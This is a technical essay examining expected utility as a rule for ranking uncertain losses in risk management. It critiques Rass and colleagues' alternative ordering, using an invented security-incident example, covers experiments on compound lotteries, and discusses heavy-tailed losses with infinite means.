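# Ranking uncertain losses in risk management: the limits of expected utility and the alternative rules

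## Uncertain losses and the expected-utility rule

Risk management means working out what could go wrong in an organisation and deciding what to do about it. In many of these decisions, the loss from an action stays uncertain even after the manager has chosen it, so the manager needs a rule for ranking whole spreads of possible losses. Expected utility has been the standard rule since the 1940s in decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to. The manager gives each possible outcome a number for how good or bad it is, averages the numbers using the probabilities, and picks the action with the best average. Economists, financial regulators and engineers have since developed several rival rules.

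Rass, König and Schauer (2016), in *Decisions with Uncertain Consequences*, start with a company that must choose whether to publish a security incident or keep it secret. If it publishes, nobody knows how the public will react. If it stays silent, a whistleblower may leak the story anyway. They argue that a conventional von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, the kind used in the expected-utility rule, cannot measure such consequences, and they propose a different ranking. To judge that claim, we need an exact statement of the expected-utility rule and some terms from probability.

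### Loss distributions

Suppose the company's choice looks like this, now with a third option of telling only the affected customers. The figures are invented and are in millions of euros.

| Action | Possible losses and their probabilities (invented, € million) | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | 6 (90%), 10 (10%) | 6.40 |
| Secret | 1 (96%), 40 (4%) | 2.56 |
| Partial | 2 (80%), 12 (19%), 50 (1%) | 4.38 |

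Publishing has a fairly predictable cost, while staying silent costs almost nothing unless the story leaks. Telling only the affected customers is usually cheap too, but one time in a hundred it leads to a worse outcome than any of the other options would.

The loss from each action is a random variable *L*, a quantity whose value depends on how things turn out. Its possible values and their probabilities make up the loss distribution. The exceedance probability at a given level is the chance of a loss above that level. At 20 million, it is zero for Publish, 4% for Secret and 1% for Partial. The quantile for a given probability is the smallest level that the loss will stay at or below with at least that probability. The 95% quantile of Partial is 12 million, because the loss has only an 80% chance of being 2 million or less but a 99% chance of being 12 million or less.

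The mean, or expectation, written E(*L*), is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures spread. It is 1.44 for Publish, 36.38 for Partial and 58.41 for Secret. The *k*-th moment, E(*L*^*k*), is the mean of the loss raised to the power *k*, so the first moment is the mean. As *k* rises, the largest losses come to make up most of the sum. The 40 million loss contributes 64 of Secret's second moment of 64.96, and the 1 million loss contributes the remaining 0.96.

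### Damage times likelihood

IT risk management often reduces all this to one number, damage times likelihood. A single scenario with a 4% chance of losing 40 million scores 1.6 million. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, equates this product with an expected value, in euros per year if the probability is annual. The sum of the products for all the scenarios, including those with small losses, is the mean of the loss distribution. For Secret, that is 1.6 million plus 0.96 million, or 2.56 million.

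On this score, Secret is easily the better option. But a manager who relies on the score treats a 4% chance of losing 40 million as being as bad as a certain loss of 1.6 million. An insurer with thousands of similar, unrelated policies can reason that way because its total payout will be close to the expected amount. A company with 30 million in the bank faces its incident only once, and a leak would put it out of business.

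The score cannot distinguish between very different distributions that share a mean. Rass and colleagues give the example of two normal distributions (bell curves), both with mean 5, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 10. Losses vary far more under the second. Taking the variance into account as well does not solve the problem. They also give an example of a gamma and a Weibull distribution that have the same mean and variance but different third moments, 933.26 and 933.04.

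In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the engineers Kaplan and Garrick (1981) defined risk as a "set of triplets" consisting of what happens in each scenario, how likely it is and what its consequences are. This definition keeps the whole distribution of losses, but it gives a manager no rule for deciding which of two sets of triplets is worse.

Rass and colleagues report that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security discourages the formula for more practical reasons. Statistics as precise as the formula requires may not exist, and an exact formula may create an illusion of accuracy. People in the field commonly ask experts for grades instead, such as low, medium and high, but they often still convert the grades to numbers and multiply them.

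Grades only put items in order, so an average of them has no meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the problem with utilities, and the same example applies to grades. An even gamble between items numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between items numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. If the top item is renumbered from 5 to 10, the four items stay in the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5 and ranks above the first. Averaging makes sense only on a scale where the distances between numbers are meaningful. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive such a scale from a person's choices between gambles.

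### The four axioms

The theory is about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Publish, Secret and Partial are all lotteries whose outcomes are losses. Lotteries can also be mixed. For example, if the manager tosses a fair coin to decide between Publish and Secret, the company faces losses of 1 (48%), 6 (45%), 10 (5%) or 40 (2%). A lottery whose outcomes are lotteries is called a compound lottery. The theory assumes reduction, meaning that a compound lottery is worth the same as the single lottery with the same final probabilities.

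Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, sets out the four axioms precisely enough for a computer to check. In words they come to this:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds one at least as good as the other, or finds them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B.
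4. Independence: if A is better than B, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the mixture containing A better. If A and B are equally good, so are the mixtures.

Completeness is hard to defend as a demand of reason. People often cannot say which of two very different things is better, and Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, argues that sometimes they should not try, for instance when decisive information is on its way. He defends the weaker requirement that a person be able to fill the gaps in her preferences without contradicting herself. The point makes little practical difference to a company that must respond by a deadline, since doing nothing is also a choice.

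The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then give up C and a small fee to get A back. She then has A again but has lost the fee, and she could repeat the cycle.

The continuity axiom excludes outcomes so terrible that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people think such outcomes exist, and say they would never risk death for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the same people would cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar note, although a car might kill them on the way. Fishburn's *Expected utility* explains that the axiom also guarantees that a single number for each lottery is enough to represent the preferences. Without it, one may need a list of numbers for each lottery, compared entry by entry as a dictionary orders words.

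The expected-utility rule depends mainly on the independence axiom. Suppose the manager prefers Publish to Secret, then learns that, with probability one half, a journalist already has the documents. If he does, the company will lose 20 million whatever it does. Each option now carries a one-half chance of that loss and a one-half chance of its original prospects. Under independence she should still prefer Publish, because her choice makes no difference if the journalist has the documents, and she faces the original comparison if he does not. This argument relies on the two possibilities excluding each other. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, but the company will experience only one of the two possibilities, so what happens in one should not change the value of the other.

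Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* does not state the independence axiom. The first edition discussed numerical utility mainly in words, and von Neumann and Morgenstern added the axiomatic derivation as an appendix to the second. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace the first published statements of independence to Jacob Marschak and John Nash, both in 1950. The original proof was still correct, because it assumed independence implicitly by mixing whole classes of equally good lotteries. Such mixing makes sense only if replacing a lottery with an equally good one never changes the value of a mixture. Edmond Malinvaud explained this in 1952. Fishburn and Wakker write that the practical methods based on expected utility "can be justified only if independence can be justified". People do violate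 independence, most famously in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s.

### The theorem

A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, one number for each outcome, such that she finds A at least as good as B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least as high. With losses it is easier to flip the sign and speak of disutility, *d*, so that smaller averages are better:

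$$A \succsim B \iff \sum_x p_A(x)\,d(x) \;\le\; \sum_x p_B(x)\,d(x)$$

Here $p_A(x)$ is the probability of loss *x* under A, and the curly symbol stands for "at least as good as".

The function *d* is unique up to positive affine transformation. Replacing *d* with $a\,d + b$, where *a* is any positive number and *b* is any number, preserves every ranking, and no other replacement does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zeros and different degree sizes, but if the temperature gap between Monday and Tuesday was twice the gap between Tuesday and Wednesday on one scale, it was also twice the gap on the other. One therefore cannot simply add the disutilities of two board members, because the theory does not relate their units.

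Li proved both existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a proof, and Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, formalised the result in Isabelle, another such program. Because the proof is sound, anyone who rejects expected utility for a particular decision must reject one of the axioms, reject reduction, or show that the decision does not meet the theorem's conditions. This basic version requires a finite set of outcomes and a known probability for each.

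### Measuring a disutility function

The standard proof, which Fishburn outlines, also shows how to measure disutility. The analyst picks two reference outcomes, such as no loss and a loss of 50 million, and assigns them disutilities of 0 and 1. For any loss *x* in between, the manager chooses between losing *x* for certain and taking a gamble that costs 50 million with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Decision analysts call this a standard gamble. When *p* is close to 0 she takes the gamble, and when it is close to 1 she prefers to lose *x*. Under the axioms, she is indifferent at exactly one value of *p*, and that value is *d*(*x*).

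It may not be obvious why anyone is then entitled to average these numbers. Say the manager is indifferent at 1.44% for a loss of 6 million and at 4% for a loss of 10 million. Independence allows her to replace each loss in Publish with the gamble she finds equally bad. Publish then becomes a 90% chance of facing a 1.44% risk of losing 50 million, and a 10% chance of facing a 4% risk of losing it. By reduction this is a single gamble, with probability

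$$0.9 \times 0.0144 + 0.1 \times 0.04 = 0.01696$$

of losing 50 million. The same procedure turns Secret and Partial into gambles on that same 50 million loss, and the best option is the one with the smallest chance of it. The expected disutility is that chance.

Her answers also reveal her attitude to risk. Someone who cared only about averages would be indifferent, for a loss of 10 million, at 20%, because a fifth of 50 is 10. This manager is indifferent at 4%. She would pay 10 million for certain to escape a gamble that costs 2 million on average, which makes her strongly risk-averse. If the rest of her answers follow the same pattern, they trace the curve $d(x) = (x/50)^2$, which gets steeper as losses grow: each further million hurts more than the last. A straight line would mean that she cared only about the mean, and a curve that flattened out would mean that she liked to gamble. (Economists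 usually draw the graph for wealth instead of losses, and there risk aversion appears as a utility curve that flattens as wealth grows.)

Her curve gives the following results for the three options. The certainty equivalent is the sure loss she finds exactly as bad as the distribution.

| Action | Mean loss (€ million) | Expected disutility | Certainty equivalent (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 6.40 | 0.0170 | 6.51 |
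| Partial | 4.38 | 0.0222 | 7.45 |
| Secret | 2.56 | 0.0260 | 8.06 |

This order reverses the ranking by damage times likelihood. Secret has by far the lowest mean loss, but she would pay 5.5 million above that mean to remove its uncertainty, compared with about 0.1 million above the mean for Publish.

The ranking depends on how sharply the disutility curve bends. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, Secret would still rank best, and Publish takes the lead only at about 1.75. Two managers can therefore obey all four axioms, agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to publish. The result is also sensitive to small differences in the manager's answers. If the manager had answered 2% instead of 1.44% for the loss of 6 million, a difference few people could feel, the expected disutility of Publish would have been 0.0220, and its lead over Partial would have almost disappeared.

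The utility curve is derived entirely from choices between gambles, so it may combine how bad a loss is with how the manager feels about taking chances. Fishburn and Wakker mention the old dispute over whether von Neumann-Morgenstern utility measures strength of preference or is a new kind of quantity, but they don't try to resolve it. The dispute doesn't affect the ranking of the three options, which depends only on the choices.

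### Where the probabilities come from

All of this assumes that the probabilities are known. But the 4% chance of a leak is somebody's judgement, and a different manager might have said 2% or 10%. The American statistician Leonard Savage removed the assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory the manager chooses between acts, and an act assigns a consequence to every state of the world. A state is a full description of the facts that affect the outcome and that she cannot control. Savage started from axioms about preferences between acts and derived both a utility function, again unique up to positive affine transformation, and a single probability for every event.

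The derivation infers a person's beliefs from her choices between bets. Suppose the manager can choose between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if the story leaks within a year, and the second if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is one of the 4 red ones. If she picks the urn, she must think the chance of a leak is lower than 4%. If we vary the number of red balls until she no longer cares which bet she has, the share of red balls equals her probability of a leak.

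The inference holds only if the prize is worth as much to her after a leak as without one, and Savage needed axioms to guarantee this. Bradley considers the condition quite stringent, because a thing's value often depends on what else has happened. The price of a bus ticket is trivial in most months but a burden in a month of medical bills. A bonus may likewise mean more to a manager whose employer has just lost 40 million.

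Savage's axioms also include a counterpart of independence, called the sure-thing principle. It says that a person comparing two acts should ignore every state in which both acts have the same consequence. An objection to independence based on how people weigh a common outcome therefore applies to Savage's theory too, even though the manager is not given any probabilities.

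## Does a random consequence defeat expected utility?

Rass and colleagues' objection to expected utility began in research on protecting utility networks. Rass (2015), in *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)*, describes a defender who chooses how to run a network and an attacker who chooses how to disrupt it. Each pair of choices leads to a repair cost, but the same pair can lead to different costs on different occasions. Public trust varies in a similar way, since a company can influence it but never fully control it.

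Rass infers that von Neumann and Morgenstern's methods no longer apply, because their theory assumes "deterministic consequences", whereas here the payoff from an action is a probability distribution. Distributions have no obvious order as numbers do, so the defender cannot say which payoff is better without a new ordering. Rass and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the company with the security incident. They add that an average discards information, as in their example of two normal distributions with the same mean.

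### What the theory assumes about consequences

Savage's theory does make the assumption Rass describes, because each act has one definite consequence in each state of the world. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, people choose between lotteries, and only the final prizes are definite.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi's *Expected Utility without Utility* (1996) states the theorem for all distributions of money over a bounded interval, including continuous ones. Rass's ranking also requires losses to have an upper limit. So whenever a manager can use Rass's ranking to choose between a few options, she can also use expected utility.

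### Can anyone put distributions in order?

Rass supports his claim about ordering using normal distributions as an example. A mean and a standard deviation determine a normal distribution, so ordering these distributions amounts to ordering pairs of numbers. Rass writes that pairs of numbers have no order because they correspond to the complex numbers, which provably have none.

A complex number has the form *x* + *iy*, where *i* is a square root of −1. The proof that Rass refers to concerns orders that fit arithmetic, in which adding the same number to both sides preserves the order and the product of two positive numbers is positive. Suppose the complex numbers had such an order. Either *i* or −*i* would be positive, and since the square of each is −1, −1 would be positive. Its square, 1, would also be positive. Then their sum would be positive, but it is 0.

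The contradiction comes from multiplying pairs as complex numbers, which nobody needs to do to compare two loss distributions. Without multiplication, pairs are easy to order. One can compare the means and break ties by standard deviation, which puts the distribution with variance 1 ahead of the one with variance 10.

We can even order all the distributions on the number line by listing the fractions in a fixed sequence and preferring, of any two distributions, the one with the lower exceedance probability at the first fraction where those probabilities differ. Any two distinct distributions have different exceedance probabilities at some fraction, so this method always ranks one above the other. No manager would want to use it, because the sequence is arbitrary, but it shows that Rass is wrong to say that "every possible" ordering disappears.

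He is right that mathematics alone does not single out a canonical ordering. But expected utility does not require one, because it starts from one person's preferences between lotteries.

### A random consequence is a lottery

Suppose a leak costs either 30 million or 50 million with equal probability, depending on how the public reacts, instead of a definite 40 million. Secret then leads to a loss of 1 million with probability 96% and to a random consequence with probability 4%.

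The manager whose disutility curve is $d(x) = (x/50)^2$ can evaluate the random consequence by itself. Its expected disutility is half of 0.36 plus half of 1, or 0.68, which makes it as bad as a certain loss of 41.2 million. She then puts this value into the calculation for Secret:

$$0.96 \times 0.0004 + 0.04 \times 0.68 = 0.0276$$

She can also multiply out the probabilities first. Secret becomes a lottery over losses of 1 million (96%), 30 million (2%) and 50 million (2%), and its expected disutility is again 0.0276. Reduction guarantees that the two methods agree, however many layers of uncertainty there are.

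In 1963 the statistician Francis Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann built random consequences into a theory like Savage's. In their version, an act assigns a lottery to each state of the world, where Savage had a definite consequence. The person has her own probabilities for the states, while the lotteries have known probabilities, like those of a roulette wheel. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, she ranks an act *f* by

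$$\sum_s \pi(s) \sum_x p_{f(s)}(x)\, d(x)$$

where $\pi(s)$ is her probability for state *s*, and $p_{f(s)}(x)$ is the probability of loss *x* in the lottery that the act assigns to that state. The inner sum gives the disutility of a random consequence, and the outer sum averages over the states. In Rass's network, a state could be the attacker's choice, and the inner lottery would be the random repair cost. Decision theorists therefore had a way to handle payoffs that are distributions half a century before he wrote.

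### What an average of disutilities retains

Expected utility can account for the spread of losses, which the mean loss ignores. It averages disutilities, and the disutility curve can give large losses as much extra weight as the manager wants. Rass and colleagues extend their objection to game theory, where a player judges a random mix of actions by its expected payoff. But if the payoffs are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, they already reflect the player's dislike of risk.

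Take the exponential curve, $d(L) = e^{aL}$, where *a* is a positive number that measures aversion to risk. With this curve, adding the same amount to every possible loss never changes a ranking. The expected disutility is

$$E(e^{aL}) = 1 + a\,E(L) + \frac{a^2}{2}E(L^2) + \frac{a^3}{6}E(L^3) + \dots$$

so every moment of the distribution contributes. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the certainty equivalent is $\mu + a\sigma^2/2$. If *a* is 0.1, the certainty equivalents of the two normal distributions with mean 5 are 5.05 and 5.5, and the manager prefers the one with less variance, as Rass and colleagues think she should. A cubic curve, $d(L) = L^3$, would likewise separate their gamma and Weibull distributions, because the expected disutility would then be the third moment.

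The table applies the exponential curve to the company's three options. To illustrate *a*, the second column shows the sure loss that the manager finds as bad as a 50% chance of losing 10 million. All amounts are in millions of euros.

| *a* | Even chance of 10 or 0 | Publish | Partial | Secret | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.25 | 6.41 | 4.83 | 3.31 | Secret, Partial, Publish |
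| 0.1 | 6.20 | 6.48 | 11.29 | 11.77 | Publish, Partial, Secret |
| 0.5 | 8.63 | 6.99 | 40.79 | 33.56 | Publish, Secret, Partial |

Expected utility ranks all three options in every row, in a different order each time. The certainty equivalent of Publish hardly changes, because its losses are never far from 6 million. As *a* grows, each certainty equivalent approaches the option's worst possible loss, so an extremely cautious manager ends up comparing 10, 40 and 50 million.

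Uncertain consequences can therefore be measured on a von Neumann-Morgenstern scale, but the manager has to supply the disutility curve. Rass and colleagues use the same kind of average in their own method, which compares the moments $E(L^k)$ for large $k$. Each moment is the expected disutility of a manager with the curve $L^k$.

### Expected utility as a probability

For managers who distrust the idea of utility, Castagnoli and Li Calzi restate the rule entirely in terms of probability. The first step is to rescale the disutility curve so that it runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for the worst possible loss. The curve then has the shape of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at or below each level. Let *V* be a random benchmark with this distribution, independent of the company's loss *L*. Then

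$$\sum_x p(x)\,d(x) = \sum_x p(x)\Pr(V \le x) = \Pr(V \le L)$$

Expected disutility is therefore the probability that the loss reaches the benchmark. Castagnoli and Li Calzi work with gains, where expected utility is the probability of doing at least as well as the benchmark.

We can picture *V* as the loss that would ruin the company. If the manager knew that ruin came at 30 million, she could compare the chances of losing that much, which are zero for Publish, 1% for Partial and 4% for Secret. If she is unsure of the threshold, she averages these chances over the possible thresholds. With the curve $(x/50)^2$, the threshold has the same distribution as the larger of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 50 million. The chance that the loss reaches it is 1.7% for Publish, 2.2% for Partial and 2.6% for Secret, the same as the expected disutilities from before.

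The same interpretation explains why Partial falls to last place when *a* is 0.5. The threshold is then almost certainly close to 50 million, with only about a 0.7% chance of being 40 million or less, so the company would very probably survive Secret's worst loss but not Partial's. When *a* is 0.02, that chance is 71%, so Secret's worst loss is nearly as dangerous as Partial's.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest other readings of the benchmark, such as the value of staying out of the decision altogether, or the result that someone in the person's position could fairly expect, but they admit that none completely convinces them. They also point out that ranking options by their chance of beating the benchmark is equivalent to expected utility only if *V* is independent of *L*. In the example, a leak might lead banks to withdraw credit, so that the company could absorb less just when it was losing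 most. Describing the outcome as "a loss of 40 million" then leaves out something the manager cares about.

### When the amount lost is not all that matters

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, writes that Savage's outcomes should ideally capture everything that ultimately matters. An amount of money often leaves out some of what matters. For example, losing 6 million after coming forward voluntarily may be better than losing the same amount after a newspaper exposes a cover-up.

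The usual remedy is to describe outcomes more fully. If the manager thinks exposure is as bad as losing another 5 million, she should treat Secret's worst outcome as a loss of 45 million. With her quadratic curve, this raises Secret's certainty equivalent from 8.06 million to 9.05 million. But if an analyst may split an outcome in two whenever someone's choices look inconsistent, no choice can violate the axioms. The analyst therefore has to settle the descriptions before looking at the choices.

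Savage wrote that what people treat as consequences in isolated decisions are usually highly uncertain in reality, which is close to what Rass says about infrastructure. A loss of 40 million could lead to a takeover, a recovery or a change of management, each with uncertain consequences of its own. Savage distinguished small worlds, in which it is possible to "look before you leap", from large worlds, in which a person must cross some bridges when she comes to them. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, he insisted that his theory was valid only in a small world.

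### When the manager cannot say what an action would lead to

Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, uses the term option uncertainty for cases where a person cannot assign a unique consequence to an action even when she knows the state of the world. The manager may know that there is no whistleblower and that the press is busy with an election, and still not know what publishing would cost. If she can give probabilities for the possible costs, she has a lottery of the kind Anscombe and Aumann allow. If she can only list the possible costs, the act maps each state to a set of consequences without probabilities, so she cannot calculate an average.

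One response is to define each state by the consequence every action would have in it. In one state, for example, Publish would cost 6 million, Secret 40 million and Partial 12 million. Publish and Secret each have two possible losses and Partial has three, so there are twelve such states. To rank her options, the manager needs only the total probability of each loss under each action, not a separate probability for each state. The six states in which Publish costs 6 million have a total probability of 90%, as in the original table. If she has no basis for that figure, redefining the states only replaces her uncertainty about consequences with uncertainty about probabilities.

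Drechsler shows that option uncertainty could explain status quo bias, the tendency to stick with existing arrangements. She assumes that people dislike option uncertainty and that the status quo has none. The second assumption applies better to a company deciding whether to replace a familiar supplier than to one deciding whether to reveal a secret.

A manager may also overlook a possibility. Dietrich gives the example of a planner who chooses an island site for a nuclear power plant without thinking of a tsunami. He extends Savage's theorem to people whose awareness changes. When they become aware of a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones must keep their ratios. If the manager realises that hackers might publish the files, and gives this a probability of 10%, her probability of a leak by a whistleblower should fall from 4% to 3.6%, and that of no disclosure from 96% to 86.4%.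 She can use this rule to revise her probabilities after she has thought of the hackers, but not to decide how much money to set aside for events she has not thought of.

In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) responds to difficulties like these by treating an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, in which the analyst compares a decision with a gambler's in a game of chance. The analogy is sometimes convincing, but sometimes another kind of argument is better. The analogy works quite well for the security incident if the company has records of similar cases, and less well if the incident is the first of its kind.

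### When an organisation has no agreed curve

A company's directors may have different attitudes to risk. A director whose *a* is 0.02 would keep the incident secret, while one whose *a* is 0.1 would publish. Expected utility gives each director a complete ranking, but it does not give the board a shared one. In a public utility, the owners, the customers and the regulator may disagree even about what counts as a loss. Rass lists repair costs, reliability and public confidence as possible payoffs, and these are not measured in the same unit.

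A board can sometimes decide without agreeing on a curve. Among the exponential curves, Publish is best whenever *a* is above about 0.06. A director with such a curve would accept a sure loss of more than about 5.75 million to avoid an even chance of losing 10 million or nothing. If every director would accept that, the board can vote to publish without settling their other differences. Otherwise, it needs a rule for combining the directors' opinions, which the four axioms do not provide.

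### Do people reduce compound lotteries?

The standard reply to Rass uses reduction, which means multiplying out the probabilities when uncertainty comes in layers. Experiments suggest that many people do not do this, and they may treat a random consequence as a distinct kind of outcome.

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, asked students in Canada to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from each of four urns of ten balls. The first urn had five red and five black balls, and the second had an unknown mixture of the two colours. For the third, a ticket drawn at random set the number of red balls, from 0 to 10. The fourth was all red or all black, with equal probability. The students then stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A random offer determined whether they sold, so they had a reason to state their true price. The prize was 2 Canadian dollars per urn for 104 students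 and 20 dollars for another 38.

Someone who reduces compound lotteries calculates a 50% chance of winning with each of the first, third and fourth urns, and should price them equally. Only 23 of the 142 students did so. Of those 23, 22 also gave the same price for the urn with the unknown mixture, so they were neutral towards ambiguity, or uncertainty about which probability distribution is right. Halevy concluded that attitudes towards compound lotteries and ambiguity are tightly linked.

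His test was strict, however, so a student who valued the three bets equally but named prices a few cents apart would count as failing to reduce. A student who entered the same price four times without much thought would count as both reducing and neutral towards ambiguity, and such students may account for part of the link.

Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido measured the size of the effect in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (2015). They offered 94 students in France bets that paid 50 euros or nothing, with three different chances of winning. Some bets had a single draw, and others had two stages but the same overall chance of winning. In one two-stage version, the first draw selected an urn whose balls were all the same colour, so it settled the result. In the other, two balls drawn from a first urn became the contents of a second, and a draw from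 the second urn settled the bet. The table shows the average sure payment, in euros, that the students found as good as each bet.

| Chance of winning | Single draw | Two stages, first draw decisive | Two stages, second draw decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 9.91 | 9.85 | 9.25 |
| 1/2 | 22.65 | 22.17 | 20.72 |
| 11/12 | 37.74 | 36.30 | 34.72 |

The students valued the two-stage bets less than the single draw, especially when the chance of winning was high, but most of the differences were small. At even odds, they valued the version with a decisive second draw about 9% less than the single draw, and the other version about 2% less. The discount also varied with training. At even odds, it averaged 0.14 euros over both versions for students from an elite engineering school and 2.36 euros for other students.

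In a second study, with 115 different students, Abdellaoui and colleagues applied a strict test like Halevy's. Only 17 students valued the single draw and all three two-stage bets equally, about 15% of both engineers and non-engineers. The link with ambiguity was weaker than in Halevy's data, since 17 of the 30 students who were neutral towards ambiguity did not value the four bets equally. Four of the 17 students who did were averse to ambiguity, all of them engineers.

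*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), however, reports a later experiment with policy makers as well as students, in which most subjects reduced compound lotteries with known probabilities as long as the probabilities were simple enough. Difficulty with the arithmetic may therefore explain some of the earlier failures to reduce them. The experiments by Halevy and by Abdellaoui and colleagues also offered only small gains, so they are weak evidence about how managers treat large losses.

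Risk managers should multiply out the probabilities before asking anyone to compare options, because otherwise the answer may depend on whether the analyst drew the scenario with one stage or two. Failures of reduction do not favour Rass's method over expected utility, because his method also relies on reduction. When the defender and the attacker both choose at random, he weights the loss distribution for each pair of choices by the probability of that pair and adds the results into a single distribution.

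### Where expected utility does fail

Expected utility can handle random consequences, but it breaks down under four other conditions. When extreme losses are likely enough, two options can both have infinite expected disutility, so the rule cannot rank them. A manager who would accept any extra cost to avoid the slightest additional chance of the worst loss rejects the continuity axiom, and no average of disutilities can represent her preferences. The ranking that Rass and colleagues propose also violates continuity, because it compares distributions from the worst loss down. Someone whose choice between two options depends on an outcome that both share, as in Allais's examples, rejects the independence axiom. Finally, if the evidence does not support any particular probabilities, the manager has no single distribution from which to calculate expected disutility.

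## Losses so heavy-tailed that expectations diverge

When an action has infinitely many possible losses, the sum that defines its expected disutility may have no finite value. The best-known example, the St Petersburg game, involves gains. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and wins $2^n$ dollars if that takes *n* tosses. The chance of this is $2^{-n}$, so each possible prize adds one dollar to the mean:

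$$\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac14 \times 4 + \tfrac18 \times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots = \infty$$

Yet Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people value the logarithm of the money. On that scale the game is worth only 4 dollars to someone with no other wealth. But the expected logarithm is infinite for a game that pays $e^{2^n}$ dollars, whose first three prizes are about 7, 55 and 2,981 dollars. A game with infinite expected utility can be constructed in the same way for any utility function that has no upper limit.

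Risk aversion makes the problem worse for losses. Bernoulli's utility curve flattens as prizes grow, which reduces the influence of the largest ones, but a risk-averse manager's disutility curve gets steeper as losses grow. So if her mean loss is infinite, her expected disutility is infinite too.

### A loss with an infinite mean

Statisticians often model large losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a level *x* is $(\theta/x)^\alpha$. Here $\theta$ is the smallest possible loss, and $\alpha$ is the tail index. The smaller the tail index, the more slowly this chance falls as *x* grows, and the mean is infinite whenever $\alpha$ is 1 or less.

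The simplest case is $P(L > x) = 1/x$ for *x* of at least 1. Half of all losses are below 2, and 99% are below 100. Now suppose that something caps the loss at *M*. The mean of a loss equals the area under its exceedance curve, so

$$E(\min(L, M)) = 1 + \int_1^M \frac{dx}{x} = 1 + \ln M$$

Capping the loss at one million gives a mean of 14.8, and capping it at one billion gives 21.7. Some cap must exist because the world's wealth is finite, but a manager rarely knows where it is. If her disutility is the square of the loss, her expected disutility under a cap of $M$ is $2M - 1$, and raising the cap from one million to one billion raises her certainty equivalent from 1,414 to 44,721.

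The cap can also change which action looks best. Suppose 40 million is the least a leak could cost the company, and the true cost is 40 million multiplied by a random number with the distribution above. Suppose the same holds for Partial's worst loss of 50 million. The table gives the mean losses in millions of euros.

| Cap on the loss | Publish | Partial | Secret | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
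| 100 million | 6.40 | 4.73 | 4.03 | Secret, Partial, Publish |
| 1 billion | 6.40 | 5.88 | 7.71 | Partial, Publish, Secret |
| 10 billion | 6.40 | 7.03 | 11.39 | Publish, Partial, Secret |

Each option ranks first under one of the caps. Without a cap, Partial and Secret both have infinite means, so the mean cannot rank one above the other.

More data would not solve this. As a sample grows, its average settles to the mean if the mean is finite, but tends to infinity if the mean is infinite. A simulation of ten thousand incidents would still produce a finite average, but a longer simulation would tend to produce a larger one.

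### How heavy are the tails of real losses?

Chen and Wang collected published estimates of the tail index for many kinds of loss. An index of 1 or less implies an infinite mean.

| Kind of loss | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Detected corporate fraud | 0.65 |
| Wind catastrophes | about 0.7 |
| Fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 |
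| Banks' operational losses | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |

The cyber estimates, from 2019 and 2020, are the most relevant to a company with a security incident. They suggest tails even heavier than the 1/*x* used above.

These estimates are less certain than they look. The Hill estimator, a common method, uses only the *k* largest losses. It divides each of them by the smallest of the *k*, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of that average. For an exact power law, the standard error is roughly the estimate divided by $\sqrt{k}$. With 50 large losses and an estimate of 0.85, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.61 to 1.09. This interval includes values on both sides of 1, so we cannot tell whether the mean is finite. In the operational losses that banks reported to the Basel Committee, six of eight business lines had an estimated index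 below 1, but only two were significantly below it.

The analyst must also choose *k*. Chen and Wang recommend looking for a range of values over which the estimate hardly changes, but some data sets have no such range, and the method can mislead when losses depend on earlier losses. When the index is near 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the implied mean. The mean of a Pareto loss is 11 times its smallest value when the index is 1.1, 21 times when it is 1.05, and infinite when it is 1.

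Even a well-estimated tail index describes only past losses. Using it to calculate a mean assumes that the same power law holds for losses many times larger than any on record.

### When the variance is unknown

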